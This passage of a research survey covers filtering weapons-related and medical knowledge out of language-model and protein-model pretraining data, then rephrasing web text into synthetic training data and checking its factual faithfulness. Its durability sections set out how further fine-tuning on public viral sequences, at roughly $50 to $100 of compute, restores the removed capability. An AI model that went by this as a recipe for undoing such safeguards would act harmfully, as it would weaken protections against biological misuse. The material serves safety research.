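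The table gives the results in percent for five models with 6.9 billion parameters. Guessing scores 25% on both biology tests. The last column averages MMLU with three tests of common sense and reading.

| Pretraining filter | Mid-training filter | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, options hidden | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Word list | Word list | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
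| Word list | Word list and classifier | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Word list and classifier | Word list and classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |
| Word list and classifier | Word list | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 | 56.2 |

By Anthropic's measure, filtering with the word list alone removed 42% of the model's above-chance score on the multiple-choice test, and all of it when the options were hidden. Both figures come from the same model, so the percentage depends heavily on the test's format. The options probably contain clues that help a model with no knowledge of the subject. The differences among the four filters are small, and with only one model per filter, they don't show which is best.

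The filtered models might have scored lower only because the filter had removed exam-style pages, leaving them with less training on that format. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues gave an unfiltered and a filtered model extra training on almost 99,000 multiple-choice questions that they had also filtered. Both models gained about two points and the gap remained, which suggests that the filtered model's lower score reflected missing knowledge.

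### Filtering single tokens

Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens so that they didn't have to keep or delete whole pages. For example, one web page in their data is about growing vegetables without soil and mentions *E. coli* and salmonella in a single sentence. They filtered tokens either by loss masking, which leaves the tokens visible to the model, or by removal, which blanks them out.

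This requires a label for every token. Rathi and Radford got their labels using a sparse autoencoder built for Google's Gemma 2 model. A sparse autoencoder breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. Claude models described each feature and judged whether it was medical, and about 600 medical features passed a further check. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. Neighbouring tokens then also counted if they activated at least one. They repeated this step until no more tokens qualified. The label can therefore cover all of "insert the catheter" instead of just "catheter".

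They then trained a distilled classifier on 8.2 million labelled tokens. It combines a model that reads from left to right with one that reads from right to left, because whether "virus" refers to a disease or a computer program may depend on the words after it. With 224 million parameters and training on medical papers, it reached an F1 of 0.894, compared with 0.812 for the larger ModernBERT.

To measure the effect, Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and calculated a compute slowdown:

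slowdown = computing used to train the filtered model / computing an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

The slowdown grew with model size for both methods, and for the largest model it was more than 7,000-fold with token removal and around 30-fold with document filtering. For models trained with an efficient balance of size and data, training compute grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. A 7,000-fold slowdown therefore means that the 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with some 20 million parameters. With document filtering, it did about as well as an unfiltered model with about 330 million. The 7,000-fold figure seems to involve extrapolation and is less certain than the 30-fold one, since 20 million parameters is well below the size of the smallest model trained.

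Answering questions is a different task from predicting text. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance whether the filter worked on tokens or whole documents. The two methods differed more on open questions that people commonly ask about their health. Claude Sonnet 4 judged answers from the token-filtered models to be roughly ten to twenty times less correct than the unfiltered model's, while document filtering reduced correctness less. One filtered model wrote, for example, that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

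Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with the labels on about 11% of tokens. When they randomly flipped some of its decisions, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can lower its threshold so that it misses very little dangerous text, although it will then delete too much harmless text. This still worked because a large enough model can learn the permitted subjects from the remaining text, but the heaviest filtering made the models worse at everything. Precise training labels mattered less, since classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents were only slightly worse at picking out tokens.

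### What happens to ordinary science

Chen and colleagues found that filtering too aggressively hurt performance in ordinary chemistry and biology most. At their chosen threshold, performance did not drop significantly in these subjects or on any of their other tests, though the mathematics results were noisy. Rathi and Radford's token filters slightly reduced scores in biology and had no effect on other sciences. When they compared token and document filters that did equal damage to medical prediction, the token filters harmed biology less.

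O'Brien and colleagues replaced the documents that the classifier deleted from the mid-training data with documents that the word list had flagged but the classifier had cleared. This kept the share of science about the same, and MMLU barely changed. Their separate score for harmless biology covers only high-school and college questions. They left out virology and medical genetics because these overlap too much with the weapons questions. A vaccine researcher would notice a filter most in these subjects, so the scores only partly measure the loss of dual-use science (knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses).

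The boundary is easier to draw for proteins because public databases record which organism a sequence comes from. Maiwald and colleagues trained versions of ESM-2, a widely used protein model, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Their broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8% of the entries. In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein, and the researchers scored how well the rankings agreed with laboratory measurements, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Going from the smallest model to the largest raised the score on viral proteins by 0.196 without filtering, but by only 0.071 with a filter that removed only the viral proteins. On other proteins, the gains were practically identical with and without that filter.

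That effect is very selective, but it also varies between virus families. For the largest model, filtering lowered the average score on viral proteins by 0.124, but the drop was 0.342 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and only 0.018 for the influenza family. The average would therefore mislead anyone mainly worried about influenza. The unfiltered models predicted retrovirus sequences better than those of any other family, so the retrovirus score had more room to fall.

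In models with 650 million parameters, a narrow filter that removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, 0.11% of entries, had over 60% of the broad filter's effect on how well the models predicted viral sequences. The effect was largely limited to the families removed. Narrow filters may work less well on text, since general biology and chemistry textbooks contain much of what a weapons maker needs to know. Anthropic has since decided not to rely on filtering against chemical and biological weapons, according to one of its employees. The employee said that narrow filters had little effect and that effective ones would probably have had to remove a very broad range of science. The employee gave no figures, so it is hard to compare this with the published experiments.

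A developer could also train two versions of a model. Rathi and Radford suggest giving the public the filtered version and trusted users one with the knowledge restored. They found that most of a filter's effect appears early in training, so the developer could add dual-use material back without starting again. This approach works only if the developer keeps its models on its own servers.

### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

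Filtering cannot stop a model from using information it receives later. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were hard for non-experts to answer unaided but very easy with the abstract. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. A model connected to a search engine could find similar text.

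How much this matters depends on what is publicly available. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person with a search tool could look up the same text without the model, so the model would add little. That seems right for a fact stated on one page, but less so for a task that involves finding, understanding and combining many papers. Capable models are useful for such tasks, but the 6.9-billion-parameter models in the study were too weak to test this.

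Circuit breaking, a form of fine-tuning that disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, did stop the models from using the abstracts. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking were the most robust overall, but no combination withstood every attack.

### How durable the ignorance is

O'Brien and colleagues tested how durable filtering is by training their models further on text about the filtered subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Further training on unrelated text did not raise the filtered models' scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking. This gives filtering an advantage for open models, which users often fine-tune for harmless purposes.

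Rathi and Radford compared filtering with RMU, a leading unlearning method, by counting the tokens of medical text needed to match the unfiltered model. In their largest models, document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens to undo as RMU, loss masking took three times as many, and token removal took thirteen times as many. O'Brien and colleagues found a much larger advantage for document filtering, but the two studies compared it with different safeguards, and one measured text prediction while the other measured answers to questions.

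For proteins, Maiwald and colleagues found that further training on the removed families restored almost all the lost ability. This took 12 to 20 processor-hours ($47 to $79) for the model with 3 billion parameters, and less for the smaller models. The training made performance on other proteins slightly worse, but by much less than it improved performance on viral proteins.

Much of the apparent contradiction with the finding of O'Brien and colleagues comes from how the two studies measure durability. O'Brien and colleagues compare filtering with other safeguards, while Maiwald and colleagues look at its cost in dollars. The table compares the two studies.

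| | O'Brien and colleagues | Maiwald and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 6.9 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
| Pretraining | 550 billion tokens | 315 billion tokens |
| Further training | About 300 million tokens | Up to 1.4 billion tokens |
| Share of pretraining | 0.06% | 0.4% |
| Computing cost | About $50 | $47 to $79 |
| Data for further training | Specialist collection, access on application | Public databases |

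The $50 figure is an estimate by Maiwald and colleagues, who conclude that anyone with suitable data could reverse the text filter for under $100. They treat 10,000 steps of training as enough to recover the lost performance, but O'Brien and colleagues report that their models resisted that much training, so a full recovery may cost more. Even several times $50 would be trivial for a determined group, and O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 steps is not a very large amount. The protein models needed more tokens of training to recover than the text models received in their whole test.

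A more substantial difference is how easy the data is to get. Most viral protein sequences are public and already sorted by family. O'Brien and colleagues used the collection of papers made for WMDP, whose creators spent over $200,000 on their datasets and tests. O'Brien and colleagues think that collecting good text for retraining could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help, and that truly dangerous text would be even harder to assemble. They acknowledge that nobody knows how good such a collection has to be. If they are right, the text filter's protection depends mainly on the scarcity of this data and would weaken if someone published a good collection.

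The type of model probably matters too. Training a protein model on viral sequences gives it direct practice in predicting them, which is one of the abilities tested, while a text model has to learn facts from papers and then use them to answer questions in another format. None of these tests measures whether someone could cause harm with the model.

It is also unclear whether filtering is more durable in larger models. Among the protein models, larger ones needed a greater share of their pretraining tokens to recover the filtered knowledge. Rathi and Radford found that larger text models needed a smaller share, though the durability of unlearning fell even faster with size. The largest filtered model in these studies has 6.9 billion parameters, and Rathi and Radford warn that much larger ones might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses.

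### Which harms filtering suits

O'Brien and colleagues think that filtering works for knowledge but not for propensities, such as being abusive or complying with harmful requests. Precise scientific facts appear in a small share of documents, so removing those documents removes the facts. A model needs no special information to be rude or to try to help a criminal, and it can learn such behaviour from almost anywhere in its training data. The team tested models from the study by Maini and colleagues, whose filters targeted harmful text in general. The filtered models were not consistently harder to retrain than the unfiltered ones, and training only on safe text can even make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. The distinction between knowledge and propensities fits the results so far, but it remains a hypothesis because the studies also differ in model size, data and tests.

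Developers still have to train a filtered model to refuse, and filtering can make this easier. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer all others. The model with medical tokens removed refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing other questions notably more often. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

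Rathi and Radford suggest that token removal helps because the model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. This would also explain why they found that filtered models were worse than unfiltered ones at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A developer using a filtered model would therefore have trouble allowing questions on one and refusing questions on the other.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing dangerous knowledge with false knowledge. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the WMDP papers, once with errors that a non-expert would not notice and once with drastic changes and repeated references to high-school cell biology. They then mixed the rewritten papers into the mid-training data of models trained on filtered data. This seemed to make the models slightly slower to relearn the subject, but gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone. Fine-tuning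 on the false papers often raised scores on the weapons questions. The papers may have taught the models enough vocabulary to guess better, and rewriting each paper separately probably failed to create one coherent set of false beliefs.

### What developers disclose

Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have all mentioned filtering harmful content out of their pretraining data. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that none gave precise details of what they had filtered, how, how much they removed, or how they checked the result. The UK's AI Security Institute likewise notes that the effectiveness of safeguards and the ways of evaluating them are not publicly known.

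Developers of biological models have been more specific about what they left out. Maiwald and colleagues report that the developers of Evo 2, a genome model, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms such as animals, plants and fungi) from its training data, and that the developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, excluded a large set of viral proteins. According to UK AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes used such filtering to justify releasing a model's weights. That argument is weaker because ESM-2's abilities were easy to restore, at least where the missing sequences are public.

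According to the 2026 *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection removed duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data from the pretraining corpus of Beam, its open-weight text model with 501 billion parameters. The company left filters for individual harms, which would include biological weapons, for future work. On a 100-question test of laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, Beam scored 61%, the highest of 13 open-weight models, compared with a reference score of 31% for human experts. Beam's lead over the other models means little, because the top five were within one point of each other and even the lowest of the 13 scored 48.3%.

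Reflection rates Beam's effect on biological risk as limited because it thinks the model adds little to what comparable open-weight models already offer. By that standard, a developer has little reason to filter its training data as long as its competitors don't filter theirs.

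## Rewriting web text to make better training data

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Recycling the Web* that filtering pipelines often remove up to 99% of the text collected from the web. Many discarded pages contain useful material that is badly written or surrounded by clutter. Researchers try to recover this material by rephrasing, in which a language model restates each page in a better form. Most of this work aims to make models more capable rather than safer.

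### How rephrasing works

In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) introduced WRAP, a method that much of the later work builds on. They cut pages from C4 into passages of at most 300 tokens, because the rewriter often lost information from longer ones. Mistral-7B, an open-weight model, then rewrote the passages in one of four styles: language simple enough for a toddler, Wikipedia-like prose, terse and difficult prose, or questions and answers. The Wikipedia prompt was a single sentence asking for a paraphrase in high-quality English. They trained models on equal parts original and rewritten text, so that the models would still learn to handle typos and bad grammar.

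A model might rewrite the forum thread about kettles as questions and answers, starting with "How do I remove limescale?" and an answer about diluted vinegar, or as a table listing each cleaning product and its use.

Later methods choose the prompt to suit the page and filter the results. For Nemotron-CC, also from 2024, NVIDIA paraphrased lower-quality pages in the style of Wikipedia and turned better ones into question-and-answer pairs or textbook-style passages. NVIDIA rephrased two trillion tokens, according to *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026). Rewrites are often much shorter than their sources. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), Wikipedia-style rewrites averaged 708 tokens, compared with 1,243 for the original pages, so rewriting probably removes some detail along with the clutter.

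WRAP's models learned about three times as fast as models trained on C4 alone. On eight tests of general understanding, a model with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 49.4% with rewritten text added and 47.4% without it. Doubling the amount of original C4 text did not help. However, about two-fifths of the gain came from one test, TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions.

### Comparisons with the original pages

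Nguyen and colleagues tried a more ambitious prompt in a method called ReWire. They started with Common Crawl pages that had been filtered with simple rules but not with a quality classifier. They prompted Llama 3.3 70B to identify the purpose of each page, plan how an expert would achieve it, and write an improved version at least as long as the original. They then scored the rewrites with a fastText classifier similar to DCLM's and kept the top 10%.

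The table gives average scores on 22 tests, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. Models of the same size all trained on the same number of tokens, so they went through the smaller datasets more often, up to about four times.

| Training data | 1B model | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 10% of original pages | 28.9 | 36.2 | 42.0 |
| Best 10% of rewritten pages | 27.0 | 31.7 | not tested |
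| Both | 29.9 | 37.5 | 44.5 |
| Best 10% of originals, from twice as many pages | 29.4 | 36.9 | 42.5 |

Adding the rewrites raised the scores by 1.0, 1.3 and 2.5 points, at least as much as doubling the supply of original pages did. At the two smaller sizes, a developer with unused web pages could therefore get a similar benefit by using more of them. Rewriting is most valuable when good pages run out, which happens later with methods such as Generative Curation that recover more text from each crawl.

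The 3B model gained 1.3 points with 60% original text and 40% rewrites, but only 0.2 with equal parts. Yu and Xiong (2025) also got a gain of 0.2 points in *RePro* when they added an equal amount of ReWire's published data to the training of a 2.8B model. Their gain is too small to mean much, since a 400M model's scores on the same tests varied by about 0.4 points between repeated runs.

Yu and Xiong also reran WRAP. It raised the score of a 400M model by 0.5 points, but lowered the scores of a 1.4B model by 0.2 and a 2.8B model by 1.4. The original pages in their comparison had passed a quality classifier, so they were harder to improve on than C4. Their own rewriter, RePro, raised the three models' scores by 2.8, 1.2 and 1.3 points. RePro has only 1 billion parameters, but Yu and Xiong trained it specifically for rewriting, by rewarding higher quality scores and penalising changes to a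 page's meaning, structure or length.

Models that train only on rewrites tend to gain knowledge and lose some common sense. In *DataOrchestra*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewrote web text using ReWire's approach with a smaller rewriter, then trained a 7B model on the result. Its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, rose from 27.8% to 32.1%. Its score on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, fell from 52.6% to 46.3%. Huang and colleagues think rewriting removes much of the variety of ordinary prose and can break up reasoning that flowed naturally in the original.

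One method is to decide what to do with each passage separately. A 1.7B-parameter model deletes the passage, leaves it alone or sends it for cleaning, and writes specific instructions for any rewriting. It deletes or leaves alone about 35% of passages. A 7B model trained on the resulting data averaged 47.7% over 11 tests, compared with 44.8% for the original text and 45.0% for ReWire's approach.

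Much of this benefit doesn't require rewriting. In experiments with a 0.5B model, the original text gave an average of 37.6%. Deleting the worst passages and then junk lines from the rest raised it to 39.1%. The full system raised it to 40.0%, but preparing the data took eight times the resources that deletion alone required.

### Code and mathematics

The largest gains come from code and mathematics. In *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*, Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining Llama 3.1 8B for 50 billion tokens, 8 billion of them Python code, and changed only the code between runs. The table shows the percentage of problems the model solved at the first attempt on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems.

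| Python code in the training data | HumanEval |
|---|---|
| Original files | 36.9 |
| Files without syntax errors | 37.9 |
| Those that also pass a style checker | 39.5 |
| Those that a language model also rates at least 6 out of 10 | 39.5 |
| Style-checked files, rewritten for style | 48.6 |
| The same, rewritten again to be self-contained and efficient | 54.0 |

The last row is the dataset SwallowCode, which scored 17.0 points higher than Stack-Edu, an existing collection of code filtered for educational value. The two rules together added 2.6 points, and the two rewriting steps added 14.5. Having Llama 3.3 70B score the files added almost nothing, although it took 82% as much computing time as having it rewrite them for style.

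Fujii and colleagues used a similar method to make SwallowMath from FineMath-4+, a collection of mathematical web pages. The same 70B model removed clutter, filled in missing context and wrote out solutions step by step. Accuracy rose from 52.9% to 65.4% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 24.0% to 31.6% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

Some of the gain on HumanEval may come from a match in style. Each problem gives the model the first line of a function, with its input types labelled, and a description of what the function should do. The rewriting prompts also asked for type labels and descriptions. On MBPP, another set of programming problems, style rewriting lowered scores by about 10 points. Many MBPP functions have unconventional names, which the trained model "corrected", so the automatic checks could not find the functions. Fujii and colleagues therefore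 dropped MBPP, which is reasonable if the aim is to measure programming ability. However, a programmer who needed a particular function name would also have received code that failed.

For code, mixing original files with rewritten ones lowered performance. A model whose code data was half style-checked and half style-rewritten files scored 41.2% on HumanEval, compared with 48.6% when all the code data was rewritten. Most of the training data was still ordinary prose, which may have supplied the variety that rewritten web text lacks.

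### Prompt, rewriter and source

Niklaus and colleagues varied the prompt, the rewriting model and the source text separately. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, usually half rewrites and half original FineWeb pages with high educational scores. Training on these original pages alone gave an average score of 11.8 across 12 tests, and training on DCLM's filtered pages gave 13.8.

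The prompt mattered a great deal. When Gemma 3 1B, a small open-weight model from Google, rewrote pages as mathematical word problems, the score was 15.3. Tables with a question attached scored 14.8, question-and-answer pairs 14.6, lists of frequently asked questions 14.5, tutorials 14.3 and Wikipedia-style paraphrase 13.1. Most earlier prompts did not beat DCLM, so Niklaus and colleagues conclude that they offer little beyond a well-filtered dataset. Still, every prompt but one beat the unrevised FineWeb pages by more than a point. The exception, extracting knowledge into textbook-style passages, made no difference.

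Using a rewriter with more than 1 billion parameters rarely helped. For word problems, scores rose from 13.8 with a 270-million-parameter rewriter to 15.3 with a 1B one, then stayed between 14.7 and 15.1 with rewriters of up to 27B. Repeated runs varied by 0.2 to 0.5 points, so the 1B rewriter isn't clearly better than the larger ones. But with ReWire's complicated prompt, scores rose from 13.7 with the 1B rewriter to 14.6 with a 4B one.

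The choice of model family mattered more than size. SmolLM2, a 1.7B model from Hugging Face whose fine-tuning included rewriting tasks, averaged 16.6 over the four new prompts. The other five families scored between 14.5 and 15.5. Surprisingly, only 68% of a sample of SmolLM2's word problems had a complete solution, compared with all of those from the similarly sized Qwen 3. But Qwen 3's outputs were repetitive, and 7,619 of 10,000 began exactly the same way.

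Poor source pages were still usable. Tutorials made from pages rated low for educational value scored 13.0 when mixed with good original pages, compared with 14.3 for tutorials made from good pages and 11.8 for good original pages alone. When Niklaus and colleagues mixed the same tutorials with poor original pages, the score was only 9.6. A developer with few good pages would therefore do better to keep them as they are and rewrite the poor ones.

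FinePhrase, the dataset from these experiments, has 486 billion tokens that SmolLM2 wrote in four formats: tables, tutorials, word problems and lists of questions. The table format scored highest, at 17.2. Much of the improvement came from one test. In an earlier run with the same rewriter and format, the score on SQuAD, which asks questions about a short text, was 18.7 points higher than with DCLM. This alone adds about 1.6 points to an average over 12 tests. Scores on HellaSwag were lower than with DCLM, as they were for Huang and colleagues.

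### What rewriting costs

A language model needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it processes or generates. Training needs about six, because the software also has to work out how to adjust each parameter. Suppose that a rewriter with 8 billion parameters processes 100 billion tokens of web text and generates 100 billion tokens of rewrites:

rewriting = 2 × (8 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹¹) = 3.2 × 10²¹ operations

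Training a model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, a tenth of them rewrites, takes:

training = 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 4.2 × 10²² operations

By this measure, rewriting adds about 8% to the cost of training.

Rewriting takes more processor time than training for the same number of operations, because processors are much less efficient at generating text one token at a time. Fujii and colleagues trained at 530 trillion operations per second on each processor. At that speed, the 7B model would take about 22,000 processor-hours. The table uses this figure to compare the two measures for 100 billion tokens of rewrites, based on reported times for similar processors. The operation counts assume that the source text and the rewrites are equally long.

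| Rewriter | Operations, as a share of training | Reported processor-hours | Processor-hours, as a share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B (FinePhrase) | 1.6% | 3,000 | 14% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (ReWire) | 67% | 88,000 | 400% |

The shares are six to nine times higher in processor-hours than in operations. An 8B rewriter might therefore use around half as many processor-hours as the training run, even though it uses only 8% as many operations. A 70B rewriter uses far more processor-hours than the training run, which only makes sense if the developer reuses the rewrites for many models or trains a very large one. The ratio is even higher in small experiments. The style-rewriting step for SwallowCode took 15 times as many processor-hours as each training run that tested the data.

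The developer could instead use the same computing power for more training. Yu and Xiong trained their 2.8B model on original pages for 50% longer, which takes roughly as many operations as running their 1B rewriter over the source pages. The extra training raised the score only from 35.4 to 35.6, while adding the rewrites without training for longer raised it to 36.7. The comparison leaves out the computing power needed to train the rewriter, but it suggests that running a small rewriter can be a good use of computing power when original text is scarce.

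### Where the gain comes from

Cleaner text explains part of the improvement. In Huang and colleagues' 0.5B experiments, deleting junk achieved more than half of the gain. But cleanliness can't explain all of it, because SmolLM2's messy rewrites produced better models than Qwen 3's tidy ones, and polite, encyclopaedic paraphrase is one of the weaker styles.

Formats that resemble the tests seem to help more. Nguyen and colleagues trained a 3B model on Nemotron-CC's question-and-answer data. It scored 38.0% on the MMLU exam, while the model trained on original pages scored 25.1%, about the same as guessing. The two models' averages over 22 other tests were nearly identical. The question format probably taught the first model how to use what it knew in an exam, which is useful but a narrower benefit than the MMLU score suggests.

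Another possible explanation is that a model learns a fact better from several different statements of it than from one statement repeated. WRAP's mixture should have this effect, since it pairs passages with their paraphrases. This explanation can't account for most of ReWire's gain, because only about 18% of the rewritten pages in its best mixture had their originals in the dataset. The rest came from pages that the quality filter would have thrown away. ReWire also reduces repetition by supplying more distinct text, but that alone doesn't explain the gain. Loosening the filter to keep the best 20% of original pages supplied just as much distinct text, but the 1B model's score fell from 28.9 to 28.2.

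Rewriting models also add information that wasn't in the source. One source page in the ReWire data was spam, with the phrase "insert excel into onenote" scattered through meaningless sentences. Llama turned it into a readable guide with three methods for inserting an Excel spreadsheet into OneNote. None of those instructions were on the page, so they must have come from Llama, and they may be wrong. A model trained on such text is partly learning from the rewriting model.

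The rewriter's knowledge could still explain the gains, even though a 27B model presumably contains much more knowledge than a 1B model and its rewrites were no better. Even the small rewriters had trained on trillions of tokens, while the models learning from them trained on 21 billion, so the small rewriters still had plenty of knowledge to pass on. The explanation is most convincing for SwallowCode and SwallowMath, where a 70B model corrected algorithms and supplied missing steps for an 8B one. Fujii and colleagues used the same rewriter throughout, so repeating the experiment with a much weaker one would help show how much of the gain comes from the rewriter's knowledge.

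The researchers checked whether the rewriter had passed on memorised test questions. They found no close copies of the test problems in either dataset. SwallowMath also raised scores from 35.8% to 46.5% on GSM-Plus, a test released after the rewriter's training cutoff. However, GSM-Plus consists of altered GSM8K questions, so it is not a completely independent test.

### A higher ceiling or faster learning

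A higher score after a fixed amount of training can mean that edited data leads to a better final model, or only that the model learns faster. In *Advancement or Acceleration?*, Wang and colleagues call the first effect advancement and the second acceleration.

Their experiments changed which texts a model trained on, without rewriting any. In one, they trained small models on seven kinds of text and tested them on the same kinds in the same proportions. One method of adjusting the training proportions was well ahead partway through, but its lead had vanished by the end. When they instead tested the models on web pages of a kind missing from the training data, every method they tried kept a large advantage to the end. Editing the data could also produce a lasting gain when there was so little of it that the models trained on some of it many times.

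In their theory, selecting data can't improve the final model when the training data already matches the target. The same should be true of rewriting, and WRAP's results are consistent with this. Adding rewrites of C4 made models slightly worse at predicting C4 itself, but better at predicting text from other collections and at answering questions.

In most studies of rewriting, the tests look unlike web pages, the models train on the same pages several times, or both. These are the conditions for a lasting gain. Yu and Xiong found that the advantage of adding rewrites for their 2.8B model grew from 1.3 to 1.7 points when they trained it 50% longer. This looks more like a lasting gain than a temporary one, although repetition was also making the original pages less useful, with almost six passes through them by the end.

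Nguyen and colleagues got more mixed results. When they doubled the training of their 7B models to 276 billion tokens, the average gain barely changed, from 2.5 points to 2.3, but the gain on MMLU shrank from 12.1 points to 7.3. This would happen if the rewrites had mainly taught the model to answer exam questions sooner. Even so, the model trained only on original pages scored 42.6% after the longer run, below the 44.7% that the model trained on the mixture had reached with half as many tokens.

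These runs are too short to show where either curve levels off. Recent open-weight models train on more than 50 times as many tokens as the longest run, and an advantage that comes only from faster learning could disappear well before that point.

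## Whether rewriting keeps the facts right

A trained model's test scores show whether rewritten pages were useful, but not whether they were accurate. The OneNote guide that Llama wrote from a page of spam might have been good training text even if none of its three methods works. Researchers have to compare a rewriter's output with the source to find out whether it keeps the facts right, and the source may be wrong too.

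### Four ways to get a fact wrong

Suppose that the kettle advice on the household-tips forum reads:

"To remove limescale, fill the kettle with equal parts white vinegar and water. Leave it for an hour, then rinse it twice. Never do this in an aluminium kettle. Citric acid also works. Water boils at 90 °C at sea level."

A language model rewrites it as:

"Equal parts white vinegar and water will remove limescale from a kettle in ten minutes. Citric acid is an alternative. Most manufacturers recommend descaling once a month. Water boils at 90 °C at sea level."

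The rewrite drops the rinsing and the warning about aluminium, changes an hour to ten minutes, and adds a manufacturers' recommendation that isn't in the source. It also repeats the source's mistake about boiling water.

Researchers measure such errors by splitting both texts into single claims and counting:

fact precision = claims in the rewrite that the source supports / all claims in the rewrite

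fact recall = claims in the source that the rewrite supports / all claims in the source

The source contains six claims (the mixture, the hour, the rinsing, the warning, the citric acid and the boiling point). The rewrite contains five, and the source supports three of them, so the rewrite's fact precision is 3/5 (0.6) and its fact recall is 3/6 (0.5). Omitting a claim lowers only recall, inventing one lowers only precision, and altering one lowers both.

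Both measures score faithfulness to the original text, so keeping the false boiling point counts as a success. If the model had corrected it to 100 °C, precision would have fallen to 0.4 and recall to 0.33. An addition counts as an error even if it is true. Yu and Xiong describe a short web page about the Gallipoli campaign of 1915. Rewriters trained with no reward for faithfulness added loosely related material, such as the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, which happened but isn't on the page. The measures also give every fact the same weight. Losing the warning about aluminium lowers the score no more than losing the advice to rinse twice, though without the warning someone could ruin their kettle.

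BERTScore, a measure that takes fewer resources, uses a language model to compare the meanings of the words in two texts. Yu and colleagues report that ReScraper's rewrites average 0.89 against their sources, where 1 is a perfect match. The rewrites therefore stay close to their subject, but changing "an hour" to "ten minutes" would hardly lower the score.

### Facts lost from hospital notes

In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) measured fact precision and recall on hospital records. They used three open-weight models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, to paraphrase 4.6 million anonymised notes. They then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to split a sample of notes and rewrites into single claims, and Gemini 2.5 Flash to check whether each note supported the claims in its rewrite, and vice versa.

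The table shows the results for two of the rewriters. The long notes have more than 2,000 words, and each chunk has about 150.

| Rewriter and task | Fact precision | Fact recall | Claims per rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, all sampled notes, whole | 0.903 | 0.587 | 68 |
| Llama, long notes, whole | 0.904 | 0.309 | 101 |
| Llama, long notes, in chunks | 0.868 | 0.794 | 297 |
| Mistral, all sampled notes, whole | 0.972 | 0.812 | 105 |
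| Mistral, long notes, whole | 0.959 | 0.719 | 186 |
| Mistral, long notes, in chunks | 0.938 | 0.779 | 251 |

The notes supported most of what the models wrote, but the models left out many facts. Llama lost about 70% of the facts when it rewrote long notes whole. Mistral lost less than 30% with the same instructions, so the length of the notes can't be the only cause.

Rewriting notes in chunks rather than whole raised Llama's recall from 0.31 to 0.79 and lowered its precision only from 0.90 to 0.87, but the chunked rewrites contain nearly three times as many claims. Multiplying the number of claims by the share without support gives roughly 10 unsupported claims per note for whole rewrites and 39 for chunked ones. For Mistral, the number doubles from about 8 to 16, while recall rises by only 0.06. Liu and colleagues explain that a model working on one chunk may fill a gap with a plausible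 guess when the answer is in another chunk.

These figures are rough because the sample had only 25 notes, five of them long. It was kept small because checking a single long note sometimes took more than 500 queries to Gemini. A test with the records of 122,278 patients gives better evidence that rewriting loses detail. Liu and colleagues trained models to assign diagnosis codes, from a set of almost 8,000, using either the original notes or the rewrites. F1 fell by 4% to 10% with notes rewritten whole, and rewriting them in chunks closed much of that gap. Predicting whether a patient would die in hospital or be readmitted worked about as well with either version, presumably because it depends less on small details.

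One of the researchers also checked a sample of the errors by hand. Most were misreadings of the clinical context. One rewrite stated that a patient took iron supplements for anaemia, when the note recorded only an iron test. Another described a patient as a non-smoker, although the note mentioned tobacco use. A third rewrite presented a diagnosis as confirmed by an MRI scan when it was only likely. The models also confused blood pressure with breathing rate and made up names and dates that the database omits.

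### Rewarding the rewriter for faithfulness

A developer can train the rewriter itself to stay close to its source. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, did this with SynPro, which extends their earlier rewriter RePro. They started with a 1-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI and trained it both to rephrase pages and to reformat them, for example as questions and answers. In each round of training, the rewriter produces eight versions of a text and software scores them. The training then makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score is:

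reward = quality + faithfulness + 3 × data influence

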